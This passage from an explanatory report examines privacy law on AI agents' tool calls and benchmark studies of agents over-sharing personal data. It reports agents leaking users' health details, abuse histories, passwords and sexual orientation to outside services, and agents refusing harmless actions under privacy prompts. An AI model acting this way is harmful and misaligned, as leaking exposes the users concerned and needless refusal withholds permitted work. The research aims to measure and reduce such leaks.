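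Article 6 requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. The most likely one here is that the provider needs the data to perform its contract with the user. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this basis strictly in *Meta Platforms Inc. and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a dispute over how Facebook combined its users' data with data from other websites. It held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, not merely useful. A city and a date pass that test, but the clinic's name does not, because the forecast is the same without it. The provider could rely on its legitimate interests instead, but that basis also covers only necessary processing, and the user's interests can outweigh the provider's. The only other realistic basis is consent.

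Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people what happens to their data. Under Article 13, a provider that collects data from the user must disclose the recipients, or at least their categories, and any plan to send the data outside the EU. The AEPD adds that if an agent brings in recipients the organisation had not foreseen, the organisation must tell people who those recipients are. This is difficult when the agent chooses its tools as it works, because nobody has a full list in advance.

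Article 14 covers companies that obtain personal data from someone other than the person concerned. If the weather company uses the data for its own purposes, it must inform the user within a month. But it has no email address for the user, and the article makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company might then only have to publish a notice on its website, which the user has no reason to visit.

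Article 44 of the GDPR allows personal data to leave the EU only on certain conditions. Article 45 allows the transfer if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately. Otherwise Article 46 requires safeguards, most often standard contract clauses that the sender and recipient must agree to before the agent calls the tool. A provider can arrange this for the plugins in its own directory, but hardly for every MCP server that a stranger has published. Article 49 allows exceptions, but regulators interpret them narrowly. Where the safeguards are missing, the AEPD recommends that organisations consider redesigning the agent or choosing another kind.

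If the agent and its model run on the user's own computer, the user has less legal protection. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, does not count people sending their own data directly to a company abroad as a transfer, and the household exemption frees the user from the GDPR's obligations. The GDPR could then bind only the weather company, and only if that company offers its service to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

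### When an address becomes health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of "special category" data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Location is not one of these categories, but the Court of Justice has ruled that ordinary data can count as special category data because of what it reveals.

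The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's 2022 ruling in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published these declarations online, including partners' names. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis explains in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that the court held Article 9 applied because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself. According to the law firm Matheson, any data liable to reveal sensitive information indirectly now needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

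In the Meta case a year later, the court applied this reasoning to records of the websites and apps that people visit. Such records are special category data if they can reveal sensitive information about the user. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, notes that the same applies if the information is about someone else. The court added that the records qualify even if the information is false or the company is not trying to discover it. In October 2024, in a case about an online pharmacy, the court held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the customer is only probably the patient.

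These rulings answer most of the obvious defences of the weather call. The call would still reveal something about a friend if the user were only accompanying them to the clinic. An inference about the user's health need not be correct, so it would not matter if the user worked there. Nor would it matter that the weather company has no interest in anyone's illness.

A very broad reading would turn nearly all location data into special category data, since almost any street in Madrid has a church, a pharmacy or a doctor's surgery. The court has not set a threshold for how likely the inference must be. An address shared by a dentist, a bar and forty flats reveals little about a person who goes there. A named oncology clinic and the date of a visit reveal much more, and are closer to the pharmacy order than to the position of someone walking past. Large general hospitals are a harder case because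 many people there are staff or visitors.

If Article 9 applies, the provider cannot rely on its contract or legitimate interests alone, because neither is among the exceptions. For a weather request, the only realistic exception is explicit consent. The ICO expects organisations to find such consent difficult to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, such as a version of the service that works without the sensitive data. An agent that sends "Madrid" instead of the clinic's address probably needs no exception for the call.

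The provider may still need one for the earlier step of reading the calendar. In the Meta case, the court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings all the data under the prohibition. An agent that opens a month of appointments to find one address may well be collecting data in this way. The ICO tells organisations to assess whether an agent could infer special category data even when its purpose does not involve any, and suggests technical measures to restrict this.

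### Whether a user ID identifies anyone

Providers often replace a user's name with a code before they contact a tool. ChatGPT's metadata, for example, includes an "anonymised" user identifier. The GDPR calls such data pseudonymised if someone holds separate information that links it to a person. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so it matters whether a code such as "user-7f3a" is personal data for the company that runs the tool.

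The Court of Justice considered a similar question in September 2025. After the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with a code instead of each author's name. The SRB could match the codes to the authors, but Deloitte could not. Several authors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

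According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind it. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether it could identify them itself when it collected their comments. It could, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions. Baker Botts, a law firm, points out that this law and the GDPR define personal data identically.

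For the provider, the user ID is therefore always personal data, and the provider must inform users about the recipients even if it sends them only codes. For the weather company, whether the ID is personal data depends on what other information the company has. A single request for "Madrid" from user-7f3a probably identifies nobody, but the same code would be personal data if the user had signed in with an email address or the agent had once included the user's name in a call. Data the company already holds can also become personal if the agent carelessly includes the name in a later call.

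A lasting identifier makes this more likely, because it links each new detail to the earlier ones. The AEPD recommends one-time tokens instead, so that outside services cannot build a profile of the user. Rate limiting needs an identifier that lasts longer than one call, but one that changes daily might be enough.

### Location read from a device

The EU also has an older law on electronic communications, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, whose Article 9 deals specifically with location data (not to be confused with Article 9 of the GDPR). This rule covers data that shows the position of a user's device and comes from a communications network or service, such as the phone masts the device connects to. Telecoms companies may use this data only if they make it anonymous or have the user's consent. An agent's provider is not usually a telecoms company, so the rule does not usually apply to an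 address that a model copies from a calendar or a GPS position that an assistant's app gets from the phone.

Article 5(3) of the same directive matters more for agents. Anyone who stores information on a user's device, or reads information already stored there, needs the user's consent, whether or not the information is personal data. This is the rule behind cookie banners. Consent is not required if the access is strictly necessary for an online service that the user has explicitly requested. This exception probably covers an app that reads the phone's position because the user asked for the weather "here", but probably not one that reads it to attach a location to every tool call.

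Article 5(3) covers only reading the position from the phone. Once the app has the position, the GDPR governs whether the provider may forward it to a weather company. Article 5(3) does not protect the clinic's address, because it came from a calendar on the provider's or another company's servers, not from the phone. It is also unclear how the rule applies to an agent that operates a browser in the cloud. A website's cookies are then stored on the provider's computer, although they may still record the user's interests.

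### The proposed amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the draft, data would not have counted as personal for one company merely because another could identify the person. That would have helped a weather company argue that it held only a code, not personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, thought the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

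The member states also opposed it. The Council of the EU, which represents their governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, the Council would keep the present definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymisation. It would also allow access to a user's device without consent in more cases, including for audience measurement and device security. The Commission had wanted to move the rules on device access into the GDPR, but the Council would leave them in the ePrivacy Directive, as EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, explains.

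The European Parliament had not agreed its own position when the Council announced this one, and final negotiations cannot start until it does. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had tabled on these two laws. The existing rules stay in force until the institutions agree on a text.

### What the two regulators recommend for tool calls

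The AEPD describes an agent's requests to internet services as "de facto partial outputs". These requests can contain personal data, but the user and the organisation may not notice them because they are separate from the answer the user sees. The AEPD warns that an organisation could breach the minimisation rule if it does not control which tools an agent can call, how many times, and what data it passes to them.

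The AEPD's recommendations are close to what the engineers who favour filters propose. It says organisations should keep a catalogue of approved services, set rigid formats for tool parameters, and check them automatically. Tools with greater potential impact should require human supervision. Small language models could inspect data on its way to third parties and remove what the task does not need. The AEPD also wants organisations to remove unneeded metadata.

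Sometimes the best way to send less data is to ask a different question. In one of the AEPD's examples, an organisation wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list, which would also give it everyone else's data, or ask the organiser about that one employee. A human assistant and an agent would face the same choice. The AEPD even expects agents to improve privacy in some cases, such as when an agent uses a website that would otherwise have set cookies in the employee's browser and profiled the employee.

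The ICO concentrates on what an agent can access. It tells organisations not to give agents access to information just because it might be useful later, and to choose tools and databases carefully. It compares this to the security principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access it needs. The companies and experts it consulted disagreed about how strictly to limit access. Some wanted people to decide in advance what an agent may access for each purpose, perhaps granting more as the agent proves reliable. Others wanted agents to have broad access from the start, because context helps them perform better and personalise their results.

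Limits on access would not have prevented the call about the clinic, because the agent needed both the calendar and a weather tool. The AEPD's advice on tool-call arguments addresses this problem more directly. But the AEPD gives no test for when an argument contains too much, and it says only that unfiltered arguments "could" violate minimisation.

### Precise location in American law

American law regulates location mainly through state privacy laws and through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. California's privacy law gives an exact definition. "Precise geolocation" is data derived from a device that someone uses, or intends to use, to locate a consumer within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet, or 564 metres. The area of that circle is

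π × (0.564 km)² ≈ 1.0 km².

Coordinates with two decimal places identify a rectangle of almost the same size. Its width depends on the latitude, so it covers about 1.02 square kilometres in Los Angeles and 0.98 in San Francisco. If an app rounded a phone's real position to two decimals, the result would count as precise in San Francisco but not in Los Angeles. Rounding to one decimal makes the area about a hundred times larger, so the result would not count as precise anywhere in the state.

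California law treats precise geolocation as "sensitive personal information" and lets consumers tell a business to limit how it uses and discloses it. The law's own minimisation rule requires a business's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. But precise geolocation includes only data derived from a device. The address of an oncology clinic in a calendar entry locates a patient to within a few metres, but it probably does not count because no device produced it. It might qualify as health information, a separate sensitive category.

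The FTC has paid more attention to the kind of place a person visits. In January 2024 it announced a settlement with X-Mode Social, a data broker that had sold raw location data from phones. The FTC alleged that buyers could use the data to track people's visits to medical clinics, places of worship and domestic abuse shelters, and that selling it was an unfair practice. Its order bans the company from selling or sharing sensitive location data, with limited exceptions. Orders against two more brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, followed within a year. The FTC also banned InMarket, which had used people's movements to target advertising, from selling any precise location data.

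These orders bind only the companies they name, and they concern data brokers and advertising firms, not AI agents. They suggest that an American weather company could face a similar order if it sold a record of the clinics its users asked about. They offer much less protection against an agent sending the clinic's address to that company.

| Data in a tool call | GDPR | ePrivacy Directive, Article 5(3) | "Precise geolocation" in California |
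|---|---|---|---|
| A phone's GPS position | Personal data if the company can link it to someone | Applies, because the app reads it from the device | Yes |
| A clinic's address from an online calendar | Personal data for the provider, and probably health data | Does not apply | Probably not |
| A city estimated from an IP address | Personal data if the company can link it to someone | Depends on how the company gets the IP address | No, the area is too large |

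### Duties that apply before the first call

Critics of relying on the law point out that regulators usually act after the damage is done. The weather company receives the clinic's address a fraction of a second after the agent writes it, while an investigation can take years and cannot undo the disclosure. Investigations also tend to start with a complaint, and users cannot complain about a tool call they never saw. The ICO calls using people's data without their knowledge "invisible processing" and warns that it can prevent them from exercising their rights.

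A suspicious user does have one way to find out, because Article 15 of the GDPR lets people request a copy of their data and ask who has received it. In January 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must normally name the actual recipients, not just the categories. An agent's provider would therefore have to name the weather company if it had kept a record of the call, but few people will make such a request about a weather forecast.

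Defenders of the law have a better reply in Articles 25 and 35, which apply before anyone's data has been shared. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into a system when they decide how it will work, as well as when they use it. By default, the system may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. A regulator could therefore object to the design of a weather tool whose schema accepts any text as a location when a city would do, without first finding a patient whose clinic the agent had disclosed.

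Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, such as the large-scale use of health data. The controller must describe the planned processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. For the weather tool, the assessor would have to ask which country the company is in, what the tool's schema accepts and what stops the model from sending more than a city name. If the risk remains high despite the planned measures, the controller must consult the regulator before starting.

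The AEPD thinks that whether using an agent requires an assessment depends on the task. A company whose agent only looks up exchange rates could probably do without one, but a company whose consumer assistant reads the mail and calendars of millions of people would find it hard to justify skipping it.

An assessment covers only the tools it lists, and an agent may use others. The AEPD's catalogue of approved services would solve this for an employer, but consumer assistants let users connect servers they choose themselves. An assessor also cannot predict exactly what a model will write. The AEPD accepts that nobody can anticipate an agent's output without strict control over its sources, tools and memory, and the ICO is unsure whether organisations can effectively monitor a growing number of agents.

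Companies do not have to publish their assessments, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they did them well, or at all. Companies have neglected even a simpler duty that is easy to check. Carrillo and colleagues found broken privacy policies among GPTs, which anyone with a browser could have spotted. The GDPR also sets a lower maximum fine for breaking the rules on design and assessments (€10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher) than for breaking the principles in Article 5 (€20 million or 4%).

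Article 25 also binds only controllers. The GDPR's preamble only encourages the makers of products and applications to take data protection into account. A developer who publishes a weather tool with a free-text location field, but does not run it or receive any of the data, has probably broken no rule. Every organisation that connects an agent to that tool then has to deal with the field.

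## How much agents over-share, and whether it helps them

Lawyers, filter designers and the people who train agents all want a tool call to contain only the data its task needs. To measure over-sharing, researchers must first decide what data each task needs. One group found unneeded data in 7% of a model's tasks, and another found it in 88% of a model's tool calls. Much of the gap comes from what each group chose to count.

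### One set of calls, two rates

The 88% comes from a preliminary study Li and Xu ran to find out whether their filter was necessary. They wrote 20 everyday requests that contained personal details, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office or asking a manager for a day off, and marked which details each tool needed. Three models from 2024 handled every request twice, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with instructions and examples for minimising personal data.

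| Model | Instructions | Calls with at least one unneeded detail | Share of all unneeded details that the model sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 81.5% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | Privacy | 36.0% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 87.5% | 34.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Privacy | 50.0% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 81.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Privacy | 76.2% | 33.3% |

Both columns of percentages describe the same calls. A call counts as over-sharing if it includes even one unneeded detail, however many others the model left out. With ordinary instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest percentage of over-sharing calls of the three models, but the lowest percentage for unneeded details.

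The gap between the two measures grows with the number of private details in a task. If a model sends each unneeded detail with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a call with *n* such details over-shares is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 20% chance of over-sharing each private detail, independently of the others, the chance that a call over-shares at least one is 20% with one detail, 67% with five and 89% with ten. Researchers who put more private details in their tasks will therefore report a higher rate per call, even if the agent is no more likely to over-share each detail.

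Some of the leaks were clear. All three models told the manager about "severe anxiety and panic attacks" and put a couples counsellor's full name in a calendar title. Other cases are more debatable. Privacy instructions never solved five of the requests, but one of these was for directions from the user's home to a rehabilitation clinic, which a maps tool can hardly give without both addresses. Li and Xu say that general use would expose less than their larger set of scenarios did, and it would presumably expose less than these 20 requests too.

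### Secrets planted in the agent's material

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) put private details in background material, whereas the preliminary study put them in the request itself. Its 246 tasks were set on working copies of a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and an online shop. With each instruction, the agent received a synthetic chat, email thread or note containing both the information it needed and private details it didn't need. One task was to write a forum post based on a chat about coping with cat allergies, in which the friends also mentioned an employer and a home address.

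A task counted as a leak if any planted secret appeared in the text of any action. By that measure, the six models' leak rates ranged from 9.8% of tasks (a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent) to 45.9% (GPT-4o mini). Leaks were much more common in tasks that required longer text. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that called for a new forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. A benchmark with fewer posts and more shopping would have produced much lower rates. The agents also completed only 33% to 48% of the tasks, and an agent that gets stuck early has less opportunity to leak.

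Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked five of the models directly whether they could share the secrets. GPT-4o gave the privacy-protecting answer 91.5% of the time but avoided leaks in only 63.8% of its runs. But both Llama models leaked less often than their answers suggested. The paper reports a large gap between answers and behavior for all five models, but the live-run figures in that comparison are identical to its task-completion rates.

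### Facts that reach the wrong tool

An agent may need to give a private fact to one tool but not to another. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents make this distinction in 2,150 business tasks, each requiring several tools. A hospital task, for example, might involve registering a patient, taking payment, arranging a prescription and handing the case to another team. The payment tool needs the type of insurance but not the symptoms. The researchers labelled each pairing of a private fact and a tool as allowed or forbidden, ran nine models against mock systems that logged the data they received, and counted how many forbidden pairings occurred.

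The rates ranged from 10% to 19% on tasks adapted from existing tests of tool use, and from 17% to 29% on tasks written for this benchmark. These rates are far below Li and Xu's 88%, but each newly written task has about 30 forbidden combinations. If an agent encountered all of them, a rate of 18% would mean five or six leaks in a single task.

How often agents over-shared depended heavily on the kind of data. In the newly written tasks, government identifiers reached tools that did not need them in 3.5% of the possible cases, addresses in 11%, other location data in 27% and schedules in 41%. Similarly, in *AgentCIScope*, agents protected passport numbers better than hotel bookings. Agents again did worst with free text, and more than 80% of the messages, descriptions and work notes they wrote contained at least one forbidden fact.

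Many of these facts went into support tickets and hand-off notes, which colleagues in the same organisation would read. The rates include both these internal disclosures and those to outside companies, although a nurse's private note in an administrator's inbox is a different kind of breach from a clinic's address on a weather company's server.

### Data the agent reads but may never send

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts leaks earlier, when the agent opens a record. Its 1,182 tasks use synthetic files and databases and are designed so that an agent can complete each one without reading unnecessary data. For example, an agent that has to report two laboratory values can request only those two fields or the patient's whole record, which also contains a national ID number and a home address.

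The ten models read data they did not need in 7% to 52% of tasks, depending on the model. These figures measure unnecessary access rather than over-sharing, because the data has not yet left the agent. But once data such as an address is in the context, the model can copy it into any later call. None of these cases is a leak if a leak means data reaching an outside company. A European regulator might still object to many of them, because the minimisation rule covers collecting data as well as passing it on.

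### Clicks as well as words

An agent that shops for its user also discloses personal information through its clicks and scrolling. In *SPILLAGE*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) tested 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites. They ran each task with every combination of three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini) and two agent frameworks (Browser-Use and AutoGen), for 1,080 runs in total. They placed each request in a chat, a forwarded email or a plain message full of personal background. A language model then examined every step and counted each irrelevant detail that the agent typed, clicked on or scrolled to.

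On Amazon, GPT-4o with Browser-Use explicitly revealed irrelevant details 182 times in typed text and 905 times through clicks and other navigation. A shop can log a click on a filter as easily as a search phrase, so software that checks only text would miss most of these leaks. The pattern reversed on eBay, where the same model and framework produced 58 such leaks in text and 28 through navigation.

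One action can reveal several details, so the rate per action can exceed 100% even if some actions reveal none. It reached 103% when GPT-4o navigated Amazon with AutoGen and the request was a plain message.

The labels also need careful interpretation. In the paper's example, a person with diabetes is looking for cheap glucose test strips and mentions that they "really want" strips with Bluetooth. Roh and colleagues class this wish as irrelevant, so an agent that clicks on a Bluetooth product is over-sharing, although a human assistant who did the same would be following instructions. In a comparison of search phrases, all three models left out unneeded health information and mostly added preferences, such as leather for an office chair or lavender for a cleaning product. Preferences are worth something to an advertiser, but counting them the same as a divorce overstates the harm.

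Commercial products differed more. Roh and colleagues gave ten similar requests to each of three browser agents and found no over-sharing by Brave's AI Browsing or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. But Perplexity's Comet pasted a whole forwarded email, including the writer's history of childhood abuse, into the search box of a therapist directory. Two of the researchers work at Brave, and ten requests are too few to rank the products, but Comet's mistake is serious even if rare.

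### Why no single rate is right

The December 2025 audit by Ukani and colleagues counted products, so it gives no rate of over-sharing. It lists 30 privacy concerns across eight browser agents, but only six of those concerns involve giving personal information to a website. The others include an out-of-date browser and missing warnings about phishing sites. Four of the eight products gave away personal data on the researchers' test pages. In the most telling test, the price of a pair of shoes was already visible and a form only offered a discount. Browserbase's Director and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use were asked only to find the cheapest price, but they filled in details such as the user's password, race and sexual orientation.

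| Test | What the researchers counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMinimize's preliminary study | Calls with an unneeded detail | All tool calls | 81% to 88% |
| AgentDAM | Tasks in which a planted secret appeared | All tasks | 10% to 46% |
| ToolPrivacyBench, adapted tasks | Facts that reached a tool that did not need them | All forbidden combinations | 10% to 19% |
| ToolPrivacyBench, new tasks | The same | All forbidden combinations | 17% to 29% |
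| PrivacyPeek | Tasks in which the agent read unneeded data | All tasks | 7% to 52% |
| SPILLAGE | Irrelevant details typed, clicked on or scrolled to | All actions | 0% to 103%, depending on the set-up |
| Browser-agent audit | Products that gave data to a test site | Eight products | Four |

Lahjouji and Colaco consider most benchmarks in this field strong within their own scope, but the rates are misleading when quoted without their denominators. None of these figures measures how often people's own agents leak, because the researchers all invented their users and chose tasks where private data was readily available. Estimating that would require a random sample of ordinary tool calls, which the agents' providers are best placed to draw.

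The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from before July 2026. Newer models show signs of gradual improvement. In PrivacyPeek, GPT-5.1 read unneeded data in 21% of tasks, compared with 28% for the older GPT-4.1, and completed slightly more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read unneeded data in 48%, compared with 52% for Sonnet 4, but completed fewer tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (October 2026) reports that in every model family it covers, the versions that reason before answering leaked less. The uneven results in *AgentCIScope*, which also tested GPT-6, suggest that newer agents may leak fewer obvious secrets but still pass on the everyday details that show where someone will be.

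### What privacy instructions change

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be discreet. Five of the research groups tried some version of this, counting Dong and colleagues' written rules. The results depend heavily on the wording and the task.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues warned the agent that its material might contain information it should not use, listed the sensitive categories and added worked examples. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 36% to 9% and GPT-4o mini's from 46% to 18%, while the other models ended up between 6% and 11%. Most of the improvement came from forum posts, where the number of tasks in which at least one model leaked fell from 89 to 18 out of 96. In the other 150 tasks, the number fell from 73 to 55.

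Such a result may not carry over well from one study to another. The instructions roughly halved Llama-3.3-70B's leak rate in AgentDAM, from 12% to 6%. In Li and Xu's study, which also gave the model concrete examples, its leak rate per call fell only from 81% to 76%.

Privacy instructions also partly reduced how often agents read data they didn't need. When Zhang and colleagues added a privacy directive to the system prompt, GPT-5.1 read unneeded data in 12% of tasks instead of 21%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36% instead of 48%. All five models they tested this way still read unneeded data at more than half their original rate.

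Roh and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they told GPT-4o to be careful not to use any irrelevant information. Its rate of over-sharing per action rose from 59% to 86%. They suspect the warning drew the model's attention to the irrelevant details. The one-sentence warning gave no examples and did not specify what was irrelevant, which may be why it did worse than the longer prompts. The test used only 13 invented users, so much of the rise could also be due to chance.

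Confidentiality notices in the data don't reliably stop models from revealing it either. Some of the records in Zhang and colleagues' study were marked confidential. When the researchers asked about the private data after the task, five of the ten models revealed it more often when the record was marked, and three revealed it less often. The marked and unmarked records belonged to different tasks, so the notices may not have caused these differences.

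### Whether the extra data improves the result

Agents completed more shopping tasks after Roh and colleagues removed every irrelevant detail from the requests, with success rates rising by up to 17.9 percentage points. The researchers concluded that privacy and usefulness go together. Companies that want agents to have broad access argue that context makes agents more useful, in which case a better service might require some over-sharing.

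That is the largest gain among 12 comparisons of about 30 runs each, and it amounts to roughly five more successes. Across the six Browser-Use comparisons, average success rose from about 92% to 99%, though in one of them it fell by 3.3 points, or one run. The paper also mentions an overall rise from 73.4% to 99.4%, which does not match its table. For AutoGen, success rose by 7.4 points in one comparison and hardly changed in the other five.

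The gain deserves attention, but it may have little to do with disclosure. Roh and colleagues removed the details before the agent saw them. The person with diabetes had asked for affordable strips in bulk, but also wanted a well-known brand, Bluetooth and sleek packaging. Without those extra wishes, the request is shorter, has fewer conflicting demands and is easier to satisfy. With Browser-Use, the measure of success also came from the agent's own model. The result supports designs that limit what an agent can read, but it does not establish that an agent with all the details would do better if it sent fewer of them to Amazon.

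In some cases, however, withholding data stopped a task. Li and Xu's filter broke four of 20 test runs by removing addresses that a maps tool needed. In AgentDAM, the privacy instructions lowered task completion for all six models by 1.6 to 5.7 points, mostly because agents refused harmless actions such as commenting on a post.

Neither case shows that over-sharing helps. The maps tool needed the addresses, so sending them was not over-sharing, and an agent that refuses to comment at all withholds more than the secret. Both cases show the harm done when a filter or a model misjudges what is necessary. That harm matters when choosing a safeguard, but it could shrink as the judgement improves.

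Sometimes an agent needs to share personal data only because a website demands it. Ukani and colleagues' test page, for example, hid a shoe's price until the visitor entered personal data that had no bearing on the price. A made-up email address would protect the user if the site accepted it.

It is harder to judge data that would improve the result of a task but isn't required for it. An agent can search for restaurants without knowing that the user is vegan, but its answer would be better if it knew. Zhang and colleagues allow an agent to read an item only if the task would fail without it, and treat anything useful for confirmation or extra context as unnecessary. They also measure success as all or nothing. Under those rules, an agent that read more and produced a more thoughtful answer would get a worse privacy score and no extra credit for the better answer.

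### Comparing careful and careless models

A comparison of two models in PrivacyPeek suggests that over-sharing does little to help agents complete tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 read unneeded data in 52.0% of tasks, compared with 20.6% for GPT-5.1, but its completion rate was less than one percentage point higher (86.5% versus 85.7%).

Across all ten models, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the more capable ones also read more. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order by completion as by leakage, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The other three values below follow from the two papers' published scores.

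| Test | Models | Correlation between completion and leakage |
|---|---|---|
| PrivacyPeek, all models | 10 | 0.82 |
| PrivacyPeek, models that completed at least 79% of tasks | 7 | 0.46 |
| ToolPrivacyBench, adapted tasks | 9 | −0.72 |
| ToolPrivacyBench, new tasks | 9 | 0.34 |

The strong correlation in PrivacyPeek depends largely on three small models that completed few tasks and opened few records. Without them, the correlation among the remaining seven models drops to a level that could easily arise by chance. On ToolPrivacyBench's adapted tasks, the relationship is reversed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 leaked least and succeeded most, while GLM 5.1 leaked most and succeeded least. On the new tasks, all nine models scored between 92% and 98%, so small differences in success determined their order.

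SPILLAGE has a similar counterexample. With Browser-Use, o3 succeeded in 93% of tasks and GPT-4o in 74%. Yet on Amazon, o3 explicitly revealed irrelevant details 483 times and GPT-4o 1,087 times. Roh and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's many indirect leaks to its being the stronger model, but that is hard to reconcile with its lower success rate.

A model can evidently be capable and still share relatively little user data. But GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4 differ in many ways besides how much they read, so comparisons like these can't show whether Sonnet 4 would do worse if it read less.

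### An experiment that would settle the trade-off

To find out whether over-sharing helps agents, researchers would have to change only the data that an agent shares. They could let an agent work on a task with its full context until it writes a tool call, then save its state. They could then continue from that state twice, once sending the call as written and once sending it without the unneeded details. Any consistent difference in the results would come from those details.

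A second pair of runs would start with the irrelevant details removed from the agent's context, as in SPILLAGE. If success rose in these runs but stayed the same when researchers trimmed only the tool call, the benefit would come from a less distracting context. If trimming the call made results worse, researchers could see which details had mattered. For location, they could send the same request with a city, a district and a full address, and find where more precision stopped improving the answer. That point would probably differ for a forecast in a flat city, a forecast on a mountain and a taxi.

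The tasks should come from real requests that people have agreed to share, and those people should judge the results without being told which version produced them. They could then give credit for a better restaurant as well as for a completed booking. The experiment would need to be much larger than SPILLAGE's. With independent runs, researchers need about 680 in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 85%. Continuing two runs from the same saved state should reduce that number, because the runs have so much in common. For purchases and reservations, the researchers would need test accounts or a cooperative shop, because sending the same order twice usually results in two purchases.

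## What a server can infer from calls that share nothing improper

A route planner needs two addresses, and a forecast needs a place and a date. An agent that sent only these details would pass any test of over-sharing. But the companies answering its calls would still collect places, dates and searches, which together might reveal something about the user that no single call contains. If so, limiting the data in each call separately would not be enough to protect the user's privacy.

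### One server or the whole trace

An observer's inferences depend on which calls it receives. Duan and colleagues define a local observer as a company that runs one tool server, such as a map service, and sees only the calls sent there. A global observer, such as the agent's platform, sees the whole tool-call trace, the ordered record of every call with its arguments and result. A global observer with a lasting identifier for the user can also link traces from separate tasks. Both observers answer every call correctly and never see the conversation, but they keep the calls and analyse them.

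Many companies fall between the two. A weather company that receives a persistent user ID sees only weather requests, but it can link a year of them to the same user.

### A month of map requests

In an example from Duan and colleagues, addresses, travel times and modes of transport hint at a user's home location, illness and religion. The imaginary requests below, which an agent sends to a single map service over four weeks, give similar hints.

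| When | From | To | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday mornings | 14 Mill Lane | 200 Station Road | Bus, arriving by 9:00 |
| Fridays, 12:30 | 200 Station Road | 8 Canal Street | On foot, arriving by 13:00 |
| Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, 17:00 | 200 Station Road | 31 Park Street | Step-free route, arriving by 17:30 |
| The same evenings, 22:00 | 31 Park Street | 14 Mill Lane | Taxi |

The service needs all these addresses to work out a route. But the user's days start and end at Mill Lane, which is probably home, and Station Road is probably work. The building on Park Street contains a kidney clinic, among other practices. Haemodialysis usually takes about four hours, three times a week, which fits the evening trips. Canal Street has a mosque, and the Friday trips fit the main weekly prayer.

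A single trip to either address would prove little, but repetition strengthens the inference. Suppose that 5% of the city's residents are Muslim, and that a Muslim resident is four times as likely as anyone else to request that Friday route. After *n* such requests, the odds that the user is Muslim are

(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 4ⁿ.

This gives a probability of 17% after one Friday, 46% after two, 77% after three and 93% after four.

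The formula treats each Friday as independent evidence, so it overstates the observer's certainty. A cook at the restaurant next to the mosque would make the same trip every week. Four requests establish a routine but not the reason for it. An observer needs a different kind of clue, such as a search for prayer times, to tell the cook from the worshipper. The platform would receive that search, but the map company might not.

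### How often such inferences are right

PrivacyTrace, a benchmark Duan and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how well an observer can make such inferences. It uses 1,000 synthetic adults matched to population statistics for 26 countries. Each has 17 attributes, four of which are identifiers: name, email address, phone number and government ID number. The other 13 are age, sex, ethnicity, citizenship, current city, birthplace, education, income, relationship status, religion, occupation, and one physical and one mental condition, either of which can be "none".

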